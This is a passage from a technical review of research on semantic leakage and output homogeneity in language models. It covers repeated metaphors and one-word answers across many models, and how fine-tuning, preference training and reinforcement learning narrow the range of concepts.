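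A stricter instruction to avoid anything associated with the word had the opposite effect. Six of the seven models then scored reliably below 50%, and GPT-5.4 chose the right story only 8.8% of the time. With "patience" as the secret, Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at high speed. The concept still influenced the story, but by pushing it away from patience. The Leak-Rate would fall below 50% for such answers, so a low score doesn't always mean a concept had little influence.

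Short jokes showed no leakage because Opus's outputs were concentrated on one joke. It told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words, so a reader couldn't tell from the joke which of those 11 words was in the prompt.

Leakage also varied with model size. Llama models with three and eight billion parameters showed no detectable leakage in stories, whereas one with 70 billion reached 84%. This agrees with Smilga's observation that small models often ignore the context. But by default, each model in the study judged its own stories, so the small models may have missed clues that a more capable judge would have found.

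All the judges were language models, and Holtzman and West left a formal test with human readers for future work. The stories were long, but the prompts were short and contained little except the secret and the task. Holtzman and West suggest that a longer prompt might hide the secret among other influences. Chen and colleagues also kept their prompts short, because a long text contains many concepts that could affect the answer. It is therefore unknown how much a single irrelevant sentence matters in a long document or conversation. Researchers could test this by inserting the koala sentence at different distances from the question and comparing the answers with those for the same text without it.

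### What happens inside the network

The best-understood related effect is contextual entrainment, which Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Llama See, Llama Do*. They found that any token in the prompt, even a random one, becomes more probable later on. When Llama 3.1 8B was asked about capital cities, a wrong answer ranked about 1,757th on average among the possible next tokens. Adding a distracting sentence that contained the wrong answer raised it to about 38th, and switching off 36 of the model's 1,024 attention heads lowered it again to about 1,290th.

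Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, found that many of these heads are useful across different kinds of question. They searched the same model for its 80 most important heads, using either a single type of relation or a mixture of 19 types. On average, switching off the heads from the mixed search counteracted the distraction slightly better than switching off those found for the exact relation.

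Entrainment could explain why Smilga's three-billion-parameter model repeated "tangerine orange". It can't fully explain "school bus driver" or "eucalyptus leaves", because those words are not in the prompt. A more likely explanation is the process Yan and Jia traced in lists of cities, where attention brings in information about "China" and the MLPs promote Chinese cities. If attention brings "koalas" to the end of "His favorite food is", the MLPs may promote what koalas eat. The same process would then produce both the correct cities and the leaked "eucalyptus leaves".

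Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, offer some indirect evidence of this pull. They told Llama 3.1 8B to avoid a concept and trained simple classifiers to detect that concept in the residual stream. The classifiers detected the concept more strongly than when the prompt didn't mention it, even if the model never wrote the forbidden word. The answers were also closer in meaning to the concept. However, at the last token of the text, the signal was strongest in the first few layers and faded in deeper ones. The detection is also unsurprising, since the prompt had just named the concept, and it doesn't show that the signal caused the related words in the answer.

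Researchers could test whether entrainment heads contribute to semantic leakage by switching off the heads that Zheng and Shi found and measuring the Leak-Rate with the sentences about Henry and Michael. If "eucalyptus" becomes less probable while the model still correctly identifies who likes koalas, the heads that promote repeated words also contribute to leakage. If only the repetition of "koalas" declines, the two effects have at least partly separate causes.

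## Why many answers to one prompt name the same few things

Output concentration, unlike semantic leakage, doesn't depend on an irrelevant concept in the prompt. It can occur within one model, which repeats itself, or across models that give the same answer. If each of 25 models always used its own different metaphor, every model would repeat itself, but a person who consulted all of them would still get 25 metaphors. Researchers therefore measure similarity within and between models separately.

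### Similarity within and between models

Jiang and colleagues built Infinity-Chat, a collection of 26,070 open-ended prompts, to study real users' requests. They started with 37,426 short English prompts from WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations, and used GPT-4o to separate the open-ended ones from those with a single correct answer. The collection includes requests for jokes, essays, advertisements and advice.

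The main tests used 100 of these prompts. Three people judged each prompt, and a majority considered it open-ended in 89 cases. In about 35% of the judgements, a prompt had more than 20 reasonable answers, but in 19% it had fewer than three, so some repetition is unavoidable.

The researchers sampled 50 answers per prompt from each of more than 70 models and reported 25 models in detail. For each model and prompt, they calculated the mean pairwise similarity of the 50 answers. This mean exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max, which come from different companies, had one of the highest values, 0.82.

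Some answers were identical. Two Qwen models wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself" as a motto for a social media page. They share a developer, so similar training may explain the match. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o shared some phrases in their advertisements for phone cases, including "with bold, eye-catching", though the prompt had asked for "bold designs".

Answers stay similar even when the prompt is reworded. Jiang and colleagues paraphrased each of 30 prompts four ways and gave them to 42 models. The average similarity was 0.821 between answers to the same wording and 0.781 between answers to different wordings. Prompts that people considered more open produced only slightly more varied answers, with an average similarity of 0.800 compared with 0.837 for the rest.

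Another test pooled all 1,250 answers to a prompt from the 25 models, selected the 50 most similar and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. It would be one if each model's answers formed a separate group. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that it would be 21.9 (25 × 0.875) if the answers contained no information about which model wrote them, because a random draw of 50 answers would miss any given model 12.5% of the time. Eight is closer to separate groups than to complete mixing, but the comparison is rough because the 50 most similar answers are not a random draw.

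### One dominant image

Jiang and colleagues also reduced the embeddings of the time metaphors to two dimensions and plotted them. They saw a large group about rivers and a smaller one about weavers, which they originally called "two primary clusters". In the current version of the paper, they call them two prominent regions of the plot.

Schaeffer and colleagues reject the claim that the answers form two clusters. In their own data, two dimensions capture only 25% to 41% of the variation in the embeddings, depending on the topic and the embedding model, so groups that differ in other dimensions can overlap on a plot. They applied three kinds of clustering algorithm to many more dimensions and found between 4 and 52 clusters per topic. That range is too wide to indicate much about the number of ideas, but none of the algorithms found exactly two clusters at the main settings.

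Their labels of what each answer compares time to are better evidence, because they don't depend on embeddings. Besides the 750 answers from 15 newer models, they labelled 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models:

| | 15 newer models | 43 models from the original study |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Answers with a thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
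| Answers with weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |
| River among answers with a single comparison | 85.1% | 92.0% |
| Effective number of comparisons | 6.23 | 7.11 |

Both sets have one dominant image and many rare ones. The effective number for the older models is misleading because one of them, QwQ-32B-Preview, answered with long brainstorming lists. Its 50 answers supplied 37% of all the comparisons. Without those answers, the effective number falls to 2.05, close to the 1.86 for the newer models' single-metaphor answers.

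A language model, Claude Fable 5, assigned nearly all the labels. A separate instance of the same model labelled 100 random answers from each set without seeing the earlier labels. It agreed on whether a river was present in all 100 answers from the newer models and 98 of the 100 from the older ones. The agreement makes random errors unlikely, though two instances of one model could share a bias. The 43 models are also not the same set as the original 25, so weavers may have been more common in the original plot.

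The river answers vary more in what they say about time. In the newer models' answers, the labels distinguish 49 points made with the river image, such as that no moment can be kept. Their effective number is about 15. But an answer makes four points on average across all the images, so some of this variety is within single answers rather than between them.

Time is also an unusually narrow topic. For each of their twelve topics, Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the main idea in 100 answers, twice with different samples. These are the averages for half of the topics:

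| Topic | Answers with the most common idea | Effective number of ideas | Mean similarity within a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | 71.5% | 1.57 | 0.850 |
| Time | 68.0% | 1.63 | 0.854 |
| The Internet | 62.5% | 2.40 | 0.845 |
| Love | 41.0% | 3.31 | 0.769 |
| Food | 24.0% | 4.33 | 0.741 |
| Nature | 23.0% | 4.90 | 0.789 |

The most common idea's share of answers is about three times as large for time as for nature. The effective number of ideas is too low for the more varied topics because it counts only ideas that appear in at least 10 of the 100 answers. At most ten ideas can meet this condition, so a topic with dozens of rare ideas could still score low.

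### What remains after a stricter comparison

As a baseline, Schaeffer and colleagues use pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. Of these pairs, 20% to 32% already have a similarity above 0.8. A pair with the same idea has a higher similarity than a pair with different ideas only about 73% of the time.

Part of the effect remains. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61.2% of the pairs exceed 0.8. This share is 1.9 times the share for different-idea pairs when a clustering algorithm identifies the ideas, and 3.1 times when a language model does.

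These ratios are approximate. The 61.2% comes from a test with min-p sampling, which keeps only tokens that are at least a set fraction as probable as the most probable token. With ordinary sampling, the share was probably at least as high. Jiang and colleagues describe the figure as a share of pairs, but the chart they cite appears to count prompts by their average similarity. If half of a prompt's pairs have a similarity of 0.95 and half have 0.70, the average is 0.825, so the prompt counts as above 0.8 even though only half of its pairs are.

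The stricter baseline may also be too strict. It uses model answers, so any style that models share raises the similarity between different ideas. If the labels split one idea into two, some pairs with the same idea also end up in the baseline. Either problem would make the remaining effect look smaller than it is.

Neither study has a baseline of human answers, but *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares models with people in several languages. The average similarity was 0.857 between answers from one model and 0.657 between answers from different people. This comparison is uneven because it sets repeated answers from one model against answers from about three people. Comparing different models with different people is fairer, and most pairs of models were still more similar than the human average. In Basque, however, the human answers were more alike than the models' answers.

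The comparison with human answers makes it less likely that the similarity comes only from answering the same prompt. But people's answers also differ in vocabulary, length and tone, so the comparison can't separate similar ideas from similar style. Counting how many people use a river as a metaphor for time would be more informative.

### Asking for more varied answers

Jiang and colleagues tested min-p sampling at a temperature of 2 to see whether a different way of choosing tokens would make answers more varied. Min-p reduced the most extreme repetition but left most answers similar. They originally concluded that the problem needs solutions in training, but now describe sampling methods and training as complementary.

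Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of min-p says little about other methods. A reanalysis of human ratings that the developers of min-p had collected found no advantage in diversity over ordinary sampling. They tested prompting instead, comparing "Write a metaphor about" a topic with five alternatives:

- The word "creative" before "metaphor".
- A request for an original, memorable metaphor that avoids clichés.
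- A request to draw inspiration from an unexpected domain, with "bonus points" for creativity and originality.
- An introduction that tells the model it is a poet known for startling imagery that avoids clichés.
- An instruction to consider what most language models would write and then choose a different approach.

Fifteen models answered each prompt 50 times for each of twelve topics. The researchers measured diversity at three levels: within each model, between the models' average answers, and across all answers together. Each alternative prompt produced more diverse answers than the plain prompt in 80% to 92% of the 108 combinations of topic, level and measure.

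The poet prompt had the largest effect overall. Across all the answers to a topic, the mean distance rose from 0.341 to 0.443, and the effective rank of the embeddings rose from 43.7 to 120.2. Answer length can't explain the gain, because this prompt made the answers about a quarter shorter, while the request for an unexpected domain made them about three times as long.

The models did not clearly become more different from one another with the poet prompt. The effective rank of their average answers rose from 6.47 to 8.14, but the distances between these averages hardly changed and increased in only one of the twelve topics. Better prompts therefore seem to reduce repetition within a model more than similarity between models.

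More varied embeddings could also reflect new wording rather than new ideas. To check this, Schaeffer and colleagues labelled samples of answers to the plain prompt, the poet prompt and the instruction to avoid what most models would write:

| | Plain prompt | Poet | Avoiding the usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common idea, share of all answers | 39% | 18% | 20% |
| Most common idea, share of classifiable answers | 48% | 34% | 35% |
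| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.99 | 3.97 |

The most common idea clearly became less dominant, but the increase in the effective number was not statistically reliable. The share of answers outside the common ideas rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. The effective number again leaves these answers out, so 40 answers that each contained a different new metaphor would add nothing to it. The experiment therefore does not show whether the prompts produced many rare ideas or just answers that were hard to classify.

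Startling metaphors could also be less apt or harder to understand, but the researchers did not measure quality. The results show that an instruction can weaken the concentration without retraining, and a chatbot provider could add one automatically. Such an instruction might not work equally well for the essays, mottos and advice in Infinity-Chat.

### One-word answers

A one-word answer leaves almost no room for style, so researchers can count concepts without embeddings. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 96 short prompts to 105 models from more than 20 developers. Most prompts had the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Each model answered each prompt eight times in separate conversations, at a requested temperature of 1. Parikh merged plurals and spelling variants and then counted identical words.

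| Prompt | Most common answer | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Name a desert | Sahara | 99% |
| Name a tree | oak | 95% |
| Name a vegetable | carrot | 92% |
| Name a painter | Picasso | 59% |
| Pick a word | serendipity | 46% |
| Name a virtue | honesty | 23% |

In 28 of the 96 categories, the most common answer made up at least 80% of the answers. Its median share across all categories was 58%. Any word would be a correct answer to "Pick a word", but "serendipity" accounted for 372 of the 816 answers. The models gave 122 different words, and the next most common, "apple", accounted for only 44 answers.

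The one-word instruction caused little of this concentration. Removing it raised the share for oak from 94% to 95% and lowered the share for rose as a flower from 93% to 85%. Names were an exception, because when models could write more than one word, their most common painter was Vincent van Gogh, whose full name doesn't fit the one-word format.

The most common answer had an average share of 64% among 87 models from major developers and 56% among the other 18, so small or unusual models don't explain the concentration either.

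Parikh measures each model's conformity by how surprising its answers are, given the answers of all the other models:

surprisal = −log₂((*k* + 1) / (*N* + *V*))

Here *k* is how many times the other models gave the answer, *N* is their total number of answers in the category, and *V* is the number of different answers, including the model's own. Adding 1 keeps the score finite for an answer that no other model gave. Suppose the other 104 models gave 832 answers, of which 790 were oak and 20 were maple, and there are ten different answers in total. Then oak scores 0.09 bits, maple scores 5.3 bits, and an answer that no other model gave scores 9.7 bits.

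A model's score is the average over all its answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score, 1.00, and Microsoft's Phi-4 had the highest, 5.30. Of Phi-4's answers, 32% came from no other model, though some of these were mistakes, such as "barometer" for a type of weather. In 25 models that can answer with or without a reasoning step, reasoning made the answers more conventional. The average score for these models was 1.54 with the usual settings and 2.10 with reasoning switched off.

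A high originality score can reflect a stable preference or random variation. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese and mango as a fruit in all eight attempts, so its unusual answers were consistent. WizardLM-2 scored 3.04 at a temperature of 1 but only 0.94 at a temperature of 0, so its most probable answers were conventional and its apparent originality came from sampling. Comparing temperatures doesn't work for every model, because 47 of the 105 services did not apply the requested temperature of 0.

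### Why the common answer wins

Word frequency alone doesn't explain which answer models give most often. In 82 of the 96 categories, models also gave an answer that is more frequent in ordinary text than their most common one. "Potato" is more frequent than "carrot", for example, but it accounted for only four of 828 vegetable answers. If models had chosen among the same answers in proportion to word frequency, the most common answer would have averaged a share of 12% instead of 63%.

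But this comparison counts every occurrence of a word, whatever its purpose. A recipe that mentions potatoes adds to the count for "potato", although it doesn't present the potato as an example of a vegetable. Carrots may be more common in sentences that do give examples of vegetables. A better test would count how often each word appears as an example of the category.

Avoiding the most common answer would add little breadth, because models that avoid it often give the same alternative. Mustard makes up 91% of the condiment answers other than ketchup, and broccoli makes up 83% of the vegetable answers other than carrot.

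Asking for something unusual can lead models to converge on a few different answers. In an earlier test with 44 models, "Name a fruit" produced four different fruits and "Name an unusual fruit" produced 12, but durian accounted for 44% of answers to the second prompt and rambutan for 34%. A similar effect could limit how many new ideas models produce in longer answers when asked to be original.

### Comparing one-word answers with people

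For 20 categories, Parikh compared the models' answers with human answers that Van Overschelde and colleagues published in 2004. American undergraduates had listed as many members of each category as they could, and the comparison uses only their first answers. The most common answer had a larger share among the models than among people in 18 of the 20 categories, with an average share of 69% for the models and 36% for people. Oak made up 95% of the models' answers for trees and 31% of the people's.

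The models also rarely gave some answers that are common among people. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of people, but it made up only three of 828 model answers. People's answers were clearly more concentrated than the models' only for countries, because 66% of people named the United States, where they lived. A model has no home country, so this category is a poor comparison.

Counting eight answers from every model but one from every person also makes the groups hard to compare. Parikh therefore repeated the analysis using only each model's most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with complete human data. The top answer received 75% of the model votes and 34% of the human votes. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people.

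This is stronger evidence of a difference in concepts than embedding similarity can provide, but people and models did not do identical tasks. People who expect to make a long list may start differently from people who have to give one answer. Wording matters too. Diamond made up 30% of the models' answers to "Name a gemstone" but 88% when the prompt used "a precious stone" instead. The 20 categories also favour concentration, since the median share of the top answer across all 96 is 58%. A direct comparison would require asking people and models for a single answer to the same prompt.

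## Which stage of training narrows the range of concepts

Nearly all the models that answered "oak" or compared time to a river had been post-trained. Their most common answers could come from the base model, from the example answers in supervised fine-tuning, or from the later stages, which use preferences or rewards. The later stages are the easiest to describe mathematically because they optimise an explicit formula.

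### How a reward concentrates the answers

Reward training usually has two aims. It raises the average reward of the answers, and it keeps the model close to a reference model, such as the version from before this stage. For each prompt, it looks for the answer probabilities π that maximise

average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

where

KL(π, π_ref) = Σ π(*y*) ln(π(*y*) / π_ref(*y*))

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is 0 if the model gives every answer *y* the same probability as the reference model, and it grows as the probabilities move apart. The weight β sets the penalty for this. The best solution is

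π\*(*y*) ∝ π_ref(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*) / β)

Each answer's reference probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward *r*, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1.

Suppose the reference model compares time to a river in 60% of its answers and to a thief in 40%. The reward for the river is 0.2 higher, and β is 0.05. The ratio of river answers to thief answers starts at 1.5 and increases by a factor of exp(0.2/0.05), or 54.6, to 81.9. The river then appears in 98.8% of the answers.

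| River's share | Gain in average reward | Penalty | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.040 | 0.005 | 0.035 |
| 98.8% | 0.078 | 0.023 | 0.055 |
| 100% | 0.080 | 0.026 | 0.054 |

The penalty keeps the thief answer from disappearing, but it does little to preserve variety. A larger β preserves more variety. At β = 0.2, the river answer's share would be 80%. If the two answers earned the same reward, the split would stay at 60% and 40% for any β.

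Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training, has the same optimum but learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers. Training can stop well before reaching that optimum. Some reinforcement learning, including the final stage of training for the OLMo 3 models, uses no KL penalty. The formula doesn't apply in that case, and any split of probability between equally rewarded answers is equally good.

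### A preference for typical text

The river would need a higher reward than the thief for this to happen, even if both metaphors are equally good. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that it gets one from typicality bias, a tendency of human raters to prefer familiar text. They base this on psychological findings that people like things more after repeated exposure and judge text that is easy to process as better and more truthful. In their model, the reward is

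*r* = *r*_true + α ln π_ref(*y*) + ε

Here *r*_true is the actual quality of the answer, α is the strength of the bias, and ε is noise. The reference probability serves as a measure of how typical the text is. Inserting this reward into the optimum gives

π\*(*y*) ∝ π_ref(*y*)^γ exp(*r*_true / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally good answers, the bias has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/γ. If α equals β, γ is 2 and the river's share rises from 60% to 69%. If γ is 10, it rises to 98%. Such sharpening could also contribute to the higher Leak-Rates of many post-trained models.

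Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, people tended to rate the more probable answer as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with probabilities from one base model and 0.65 with those from another.

However, equally correct answers can differ in quality. Some are clumsy or hard to follow, and these are often less probable. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that text sampled to be improbable is often defective. Some of the estimated bias may therefore be a reasonable preference for clear writing.

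The size of the estimate is also hard to use because the test measured the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to 0.0057 in the formula. If ratings and rewards had the same scale and β were 0.05, γ would be 1.11, compared with 12.4 without the conversion. The data support the direction of the bias, but they don't show it is strong enough to cause most of the narrowing.

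*Is the Judge Its Twin?* reports that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge.

### Asking for a distribution

Even if training has narrowed the answers to one request, a different request may still produce variety. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of request. Asking for one joke about coffee produces the most typical joke, asking for five produces a list of related jokes, and asking for five with their probabilities should produce something closer to the range of jokes the base model learned. They call the third method Verbalized Sampling. In their prompt, they ask for five responses, each with a numerical probability, and tell the model to sample at random from the full distribution. In a variant, they ask only for responses with a probability below 0.10.

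In creative writing, Verbalized Sampling made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests, and it recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Direct requests for US states kept producing California and Texas. Over ten trials with Verbalized Sampling, the average probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet stated were close to the states' frequencies in RedPajama, a public collection of training text (KL divergence 0.12).

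Verbalized Sampling may help because the model writes several answers in one response, rather than because it states their probabilities. A model that writes five jokes in one response can avoid repeating the earlier ones, whereas five separate requests can all produce the same joke. In an appendix, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares Verbalized Sampling with a plain request for all possible answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 92.8% and Verbalized Sampling 87.2%. For a Llama model with eight billion parameters, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. However, Zhang and colleagues found that Verbalized Sampling outperformed plain lists in creative writing, so its benefit may depend on the task.

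### Losses by stage in OLMo 3

Typicality bias would act through preference data, but much of the narrowing happens before preference training begins. Many early comparisons could not detect this because they compared only base models with finished ones. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) looked at concepts in particular. According to *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, it used associations between words and colours and found less conceptual diversity after alignment. Alignment is the training that makes a model follow instructions and human preferences. Colour names, like Parikh's one-word answers, leave little room for style, but a difference between base and aligned models doesn't show which stage of training caused it.

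Karouzos and colleagues measured the stages separately in the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 models, which have three lines of post-training. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models answer directly. The six RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The study covered 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions, with 16 answers per prompt. The table gives the change in mean embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance:

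| Line | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Fine-tuning for Instruct starts from the fine-tuned Think model. That model retained only 38% of the base model's diversity, and the Instruct fine-tuning raises this to 62%. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore widen a model's range as well as narrow it.

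Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. Two related models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the roughly 2.3 million example answers for Think. The examples for Instruct came from more sources, including three generations of GPT models. This is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in format and content, and the two lines had different starting points. An experiment that changed only the number of source models would be a better test.

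The averages also hide a difference between tasks:

| Task | Line | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Think | −56 | −6 | −1 |
| Stories | Instruct | −49 | −9 | −4 |
| Contested questions (PRISM) | Think | −75 | −3 | +1 |
| Contested questions (PRISM) | Instruct | −65 | −11 | −1 |
| News summaries (XSum) | Think | −80 | −6 | +6 |
| News summaries (XSum) | Instruct | −37 | −44 | 0 |

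For stories and contested questions, most of the loss of concept breadth occurs by the end of fine-tuning in both model lines. The large average loss from preference training in Instruct comes mainly from summaries, questions about common misconceptions, and some of the code and mathematics tasks. Fine-tuning therefore reduces breadth more than preference training does on the open-ended requests where breadth matters most, at least in these models.

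The 93% for RL-Zero doesn't show that reinforcement learning is harmless, because the training seems to have left the models' storytelling largely unchanged. They had no reward for good stories, and a judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half of the time. The effect of reinforcement learning depends on what it rewards. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions, the variant with general rewards kept only 49% of the base model's diversity, while the variant with mathematical rewards kept 97%.

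As with the stories, answers to the contested questions became more varied in wording but narrower in content. Lexical variety rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.74 in the final Think model, while the mean distance between embeddings fell from 0.41 to 0.09. Across all 15 tasks, the Vendi score of 16 answers fell from about 3.4 to 1.8 in both finished lines. A user who compares a few answers may notice the different phrasing but miss the similar content.

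### Similarity after each stage

*Is Convergence Inevitable?*, by Alexandrine Fortier, Hazel Chen and Peter West, argues that fine-tuning mostly reveals a narrowness the base model already has. They gave the 100 main test prompts from Infinity-Chat to OLMo 3 and to Tülu 3, a family of open models built on Llama 3.1. These are the mean similarities between 50 answers to the same prompt:

| Model | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
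|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that similarity is already high after fine-tuning and that the later stages increase it only modestly. That conclusion understates the change in Tülu 3, where preference training removed about a third of the remaining distance between answers, compared with 13% to 15% in OLMo 3. The scores also include similarity that comes from answering the same prompt, a central issue in the dispute over *Artificial Hivemind*.

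The prompts whose answers were most similar after fine-tuning mostly also had the most similar answers after the later stages (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99). The later stages therefore strengthen an existing pattern more than they create a new one. The comparison doesn't include a base model, so it can't show whether the pattern began in fine-tuning or earlier.

### Teaching a model new metaphors

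To find out, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples that contained no requests for metaphors, plus 30 metaphors in the form "[topic] is a [image]". None of the 30 used the five test topics or images likely to come up for those topics. For most topics, the fine-tuned model still clearly favoured certain images, such as a river for time and a photograph for nostalgia. It can't have copied these from the examples, so the pattern probably came from the base model.

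The researchers then added one metaphor for each test topic. When the metaphor used the model's most common image for that topic, the image appeared in 48% to 92% of the new answers, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1% to 12%. The model never adopted implausible food images, such as time as a sandwich or nostalgia as a cupcake, from a single example.

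The sandwich did take hold, however, with five to seven copies of the example. Training went through the data 14 times, so the model was trained on the sandwich about 70 to 98 times, compared with 14 times for a single copy. The paper's conclusion that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it is too strong. Fine-tuning can introduce a new dominant answer, but it needs more examples if that answer was unlikely beforehand.

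The food metaphors also had an effect that the paper gives little attention. Its main experiments train a small set of added weights, but it repeats some of them with all the model's weights:

| Topic | Favourite image | No added metaphor | Favourite added | Food image added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river | 57% | 90% | 39% |
| Nostalgia | photograph | 79% | 75% | 32% |
| Doubt | shadow | 20% | 39% | 16% |
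| Language | map | 31% | 59% | 18% |
| Hope | seed | 30% | 60% | 26% |

The first column of percentages is calculated from the changes the paper reports. After one food metaphor per topic, the favourite image became less common for all five topics, with its average share falling from 43% to 26%, although no answer used a food image. An unusual example may teach the model to be less conventional without teaching it that image. But another common image could have replaced the favourite, so confirming that the answers became broader would require counting all the images.

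This result weakens the paper's suggestion that more varied fine-tuning data might not directly solve the problem. It also fits the recovery in the Instruct line of OLMo 3. The data may have more influence on how often a model produces its most common image than on which image that is.

The metaphor experiments are much smaller than commercial fine-tuning, which can use millions of examples. If thousands of those examples come from models that already overuse river metaphors, the same image may recur far more than seven times. The experiments therefore show that favourite metaphors can come from the base model alone, but they don't measure how much fine-tuning data adds in practice.

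### Whether training creates or reveals the narrowing

Base models can also produce narrow answers without further training. Fortier and colleagues asked three of them to complete "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". The answers varied and included a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers added "Sure! Happy to help." before the prompt, 87% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers compared time to a river, while 85% of OLMo 3 7B's and 76% of Qwen3 8B's compared it to a thief.

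Example metaphors in the prompt had a similar effect, but it depended on the examples. These are the results for time:

| Examples in the prompt | River | Thief | Other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common metaphors | 82% | 17% | 1% |
| Less conventional metaphors | 27% | 2% | 71% |
| One common, one less conventional, one implausible | 64% | 15% | 21% |

With the less conventional examples, there were 26 different images among the others, and no image from the examples came up especially often. A base model's range therefore depends on what kind of text the prompt resembles, so there is no single level of breadth for post-training to preserve or reduce.

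This makes it hard to tell from one prompt what post-training has changed. Suppose a base model has learned from school worksheets, in which 90% of metaphors for time use a river, and from experimental poems, in which 10% do. If a short prompt is equally likely to come from either source, the model uses a river 50% of the time. Fine-tuning it to always write like a worksheet raises this to 90%, even though the model can still write the poems. Sharpening could have almost the same effect. If the other half of the answers is split equally among ten images, a γ of 2 raises the river's share to 91%.

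Asking for experimental poems could distinguish the two explanations. The poems should be as varied as before if fine-tuning only selected a style, but narrower if it sharpened the probabilities in every context. Verbalized Sampling recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity, which suggests that some of the variety is still present in the fine-tuned model, though the recovered answers may not contain the same ideas as the base model's.

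Neither explanation fully accounts for changes in the most common image. The OLMo 3 7B base model most often describes time as a thief, but the paper's sample answers from all three of its post-trained stages describe time as a river. Among equally good answers, sharpening can't make a less common image the most common one. The requests were worded differently, which could explain part of the change, but a difference in quality ratings or the content of the fine-tuning data could also have caused it.

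A base model's greater variety can come from wrong answers. In the programming test HumanEval, the mean distance between the OLMo base model's answers was 0.41, but between its correct answers it was 0.12. For the final Instruct model's correct answers, it was 0.09. Most of the apparent loss of variety therefore came from removing wrong programs. In mathematics, 57% to 64% of the loss remained among correct answers, so the range of good answers narrowed too.

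Stories have no such filter. A judge model preferred the finished OLMo models' stories to the base model's about 97% of the time, so some of the lost variety was probably weak writing. But judge models may favour typical stories. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites work by Tutone and colleagues (2026) in which a judge of creative writing preferred typical AI style to human unpredictability.

The papers' findings conflict less than their conclusions do. A base model already favours some concepts when the prompt suggests conventional writing. Fine-tuning makes that kind of writing the default and can strengthen or weaken those preferences, depending on the training examples. Preference training can then concentrate the answers further, and its effect is larger in Tülu 3 than in OLMo 3. None of the studies measures how much each process affects concept breadth, because the stage comparisons rely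 on embedding distances and the counts of images cover only a few metaphor topics.

### Removing the reasoning

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when a model is used can't solve the problem by themselves. They base this partly on a test in which they inserted an empty reasoning section, so that the Think models answered immediately instead of writing out their reasoning first. They report that this did not restore diversity on any task, and infer that the narrowing comes from the weights rather than from the written reasoning.

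Their own measurements are less uniform. These are the mean distances between answers, where the last two columns both refer to the final Think model:

| Task | Base model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post summaries (TL;DR) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |
| Stories | 0.540 | 0.199 | 0.245 |
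| Contested questions (PRISM) | 0.408 | 0.091 | 0.102 |

For forum posts, the distance returned almost to the base model's level. The summaries also got worse, beating reference summaries in 12.5% of comparisons, down from 38.2%, so some of the extra variety probably came from mistakes. For contested questions and stories, the change was small, which supports the claim that written reasoning is not the main cause of the narrowing there.

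But this test shows little about prompting in general, because it removed the reasoning without changing the request. The same weights produce different probabilities for each prompt, which can be concentrated on a few ideas for "Write a metaphor about time" and spread more widely for a request for something startling. Schaeffer and colleagues' poet prompt made the most common idea less dominant without changing the weights.
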